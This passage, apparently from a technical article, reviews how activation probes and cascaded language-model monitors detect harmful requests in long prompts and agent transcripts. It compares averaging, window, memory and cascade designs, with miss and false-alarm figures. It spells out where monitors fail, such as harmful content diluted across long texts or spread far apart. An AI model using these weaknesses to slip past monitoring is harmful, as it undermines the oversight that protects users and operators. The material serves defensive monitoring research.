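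The average makes these probes extremely sensitive to dilution. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each, all other tokens score −0.1, and the probe flags any text with an average above zero. In a text of 200 tokens, the average is

(20 × 5 − 180 × 0.1) / 200 = +0.41,

so the probe flags it. Above 1,020 tokens the average is negative. At 20,000 tokens it is −0.095, almost the same as the −0.1 of a completely harmless text.

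Cunningham and colleagues addressed this with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most influence:

new average = 0.5 × current token's score + 0.5 × previous average.

The probe's final score is the highest value this average reaches in the text. In the example, the average rises to 4.8 after five harmful tokens and to almost exactly 5 after 20, regardless of the text's length.

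Taking the highest value has the same problem as chunking, because a longer text contains more places where harmless words might score high by chance. A single stray token with a score of +5 raises the moving average to 2.45. Kramár and colleagues reduced this risk with a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. If all ten tokens counted equally, one stray token would raise its window's average only to 0.41, while ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +5, would still average 5. The actual probe weights the tokens in each window using learned attention.

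### Probes on prompts of up to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used the same short and long test prompts on which Flash Lite had missed 55% of the long harmful requests:

| How the probe combines tokens | Harmful requests missed, short | Harmful requests missed, long | Harmless long prompts flagged |
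|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single token for each head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The probe that averaged all tokens missed almost every harmful request in the long prompts, as expected from the arithmetic. The attention probe did little better. It weights tokens with softmax, so it is subject to the same dilution as a language model's attention heads. Training it on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. The window probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

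Every method that took the highest value caught nearly all the harmful requests, but their false alarm rates varied widely. A version of the single-token probe with 20 heads missed no long harmful requests but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Some of these false alarms are a calibration problem, because Kramár and colleagues set every threshold using short prompts. An operator with a sample of long harmless prompts could set a higher threshold for long inputs.

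The window probe missed far fewer long harmful requests than Flash Lite, though it flagged more harmless long prompts (1.2% versus 0.2%). Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. But the test covered only one kind of misuse, and each harmful request sat in one place before, after or among blocks of code. A ten-token window can't connect events that are far apart.

### Adding memory

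In the moving average, each new token halves the influence of everything before it, so after ten tokens a score of 5 contributes less than 0.005. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that can retain information for much longer. It keeps a small internal state and updates it at every token, by an amount that depends on the token. The state can therefore change little during routine output and still hold what a user said much earlier about the purpose of the work.

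The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. Researchers at the company trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations with agents. Half of the conversations had more than 18,600 tokens, and the longest had 221,000. Because each chunk had its own label, the probe learned where in a conversation the harm was.

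Alfano and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample. The probe then detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model that read the same chunks with the preceding conversation. Part of that gap is probably because the probe was trained on a million labels made by the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On single requests outside the agent data, Kimi K3 and two other language models did slightly better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

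Even with memory, the probe became worse at detection as more text came before a chunk. So did every other monitor in the test, but the probe remained the best at every length. Alfano and colleagues caution that the later chunks also differed in content, and only 29 conversations reached 128,000 tokens.

The probe with memory was better than simpler probes at locating harm, but about equally good at deciding whether a conversation contained any. An operator who needs only one verdict per transcript may therefore gain little from the memory.

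The probe rarely raised false alarms on real work, flagging 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions of up to a million tokens. The language models flagged at most 0.09%, but they classified whole sessions using separately chosen thresholds, whereas the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

With 64 users at once, running the probe on the same chips as Beam cut the system's token output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth chip to itself, output fell by only 0.6%.

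### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

In a cascade, a cheap monitor decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. It accepted prompts that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and passed the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge.

Passing about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and cost roughly one fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. The error measure combined false alarms and misses, with extra weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the reduction in error is less certain than the saving.

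If 8% of the prompts accounted for about 2% of the cost, they must have been about a quarter as expensive as the average prompt, probably because they were shorter. An operator whose uncertain cases are as long as the rest would pay about 8% of the full price instead of 2%.

Sending more cases to Flash, the larger model, reduced the error only up to a point. Beyond that, the error rose because Flash was replacing the probe's correct classifications with wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more expensive model, was a worse second stage than Flash at every price.

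Cunningham and colleagues found similar savings with a simpler cascade, in which the first stage could only accept a prompt or pass it on. If a moving-average probe uses 0.1% of the large model's compute and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the cascade uses 5.1% of the large model's compute in total. In their tests, cascades cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Sometimes a cascade did slightly better than its second stage alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first cleared some harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

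Auto mode's classifier is also a cascade, but it uses the same model for both stages. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons about the actions the first flagged. Of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage flagged 850, and the second kept 40 of those flags. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged, which raised the miss rate on real overstepping from 6.6% to 17%.

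Cascades can make chunking practical. Suppose a small monitor reads each text in 128 chunks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, so that 72% of harmless texts have at least one flagged chunk. If a larger model rereads only the flagged chunks and wrongly confirms 1% of them, it reads only about 1% of the text, and the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged falls to 1.3%. In practice the share would be higher, because different models often wrongly flag the same passages.

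The larger model in the second stage can still miss what the first stage correctly flagged if it has to read the whole of a long transcript. If the first stage is a probe that scores every token, the operator can avoid this by sending the larger model only the text around the highest score.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Cost | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
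| Chunking | F1 on the longest texts rose from 0.40 to 0.78 | Up to 2.9 times the tokens | More false alarms, and evidence spread over several chunks |
| Trimming | Steady block rate in longer sessions | Fewer tokens | Omitted text may matter |
| Reminders and repeated checks | More obvious or recent harm caught | About 25 times the tokens for 50 full checks | Subtler harm |
| Sharpened attention | F1 on the longest texts rose from 0.40 to 0.56 | Up to 1.8 times the tokens | Most of the loss on very long texts |
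| Fine-tuning | Large gain on near-identical harm | Training data and computation | Other kinds of harm |
| Window probe | 3.0% of long harmful requests missed, against 99.1% with averaging | Almost nothing after training | Events that are far apart |
| Cascade | Slightly lower error than the large model alone | About 2% to 10% of the large model's cost | Harm that the first stage accepts |

These benefits come from different tests, so the remedies can't be ranked directly from the table. Chen and colleagues did compare chunking and sharpening on the same texts, and chunking did much better on the longest ones.

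The options also depend on the operator's access to the model. An operator who buys a finished model through an online service can split the input into chunks, trim it, repeat checks and build a cascade from two language models. Sharpening attention requires an open model, and a probe requires access to the activations of the model that processes the text. A company that monitors its own model, as Google does with Gemini, can reuse activations it has already computed. Anyone else would have to run an open model over the whole transcript to produce them, losing most of the compute savings a probe offers.
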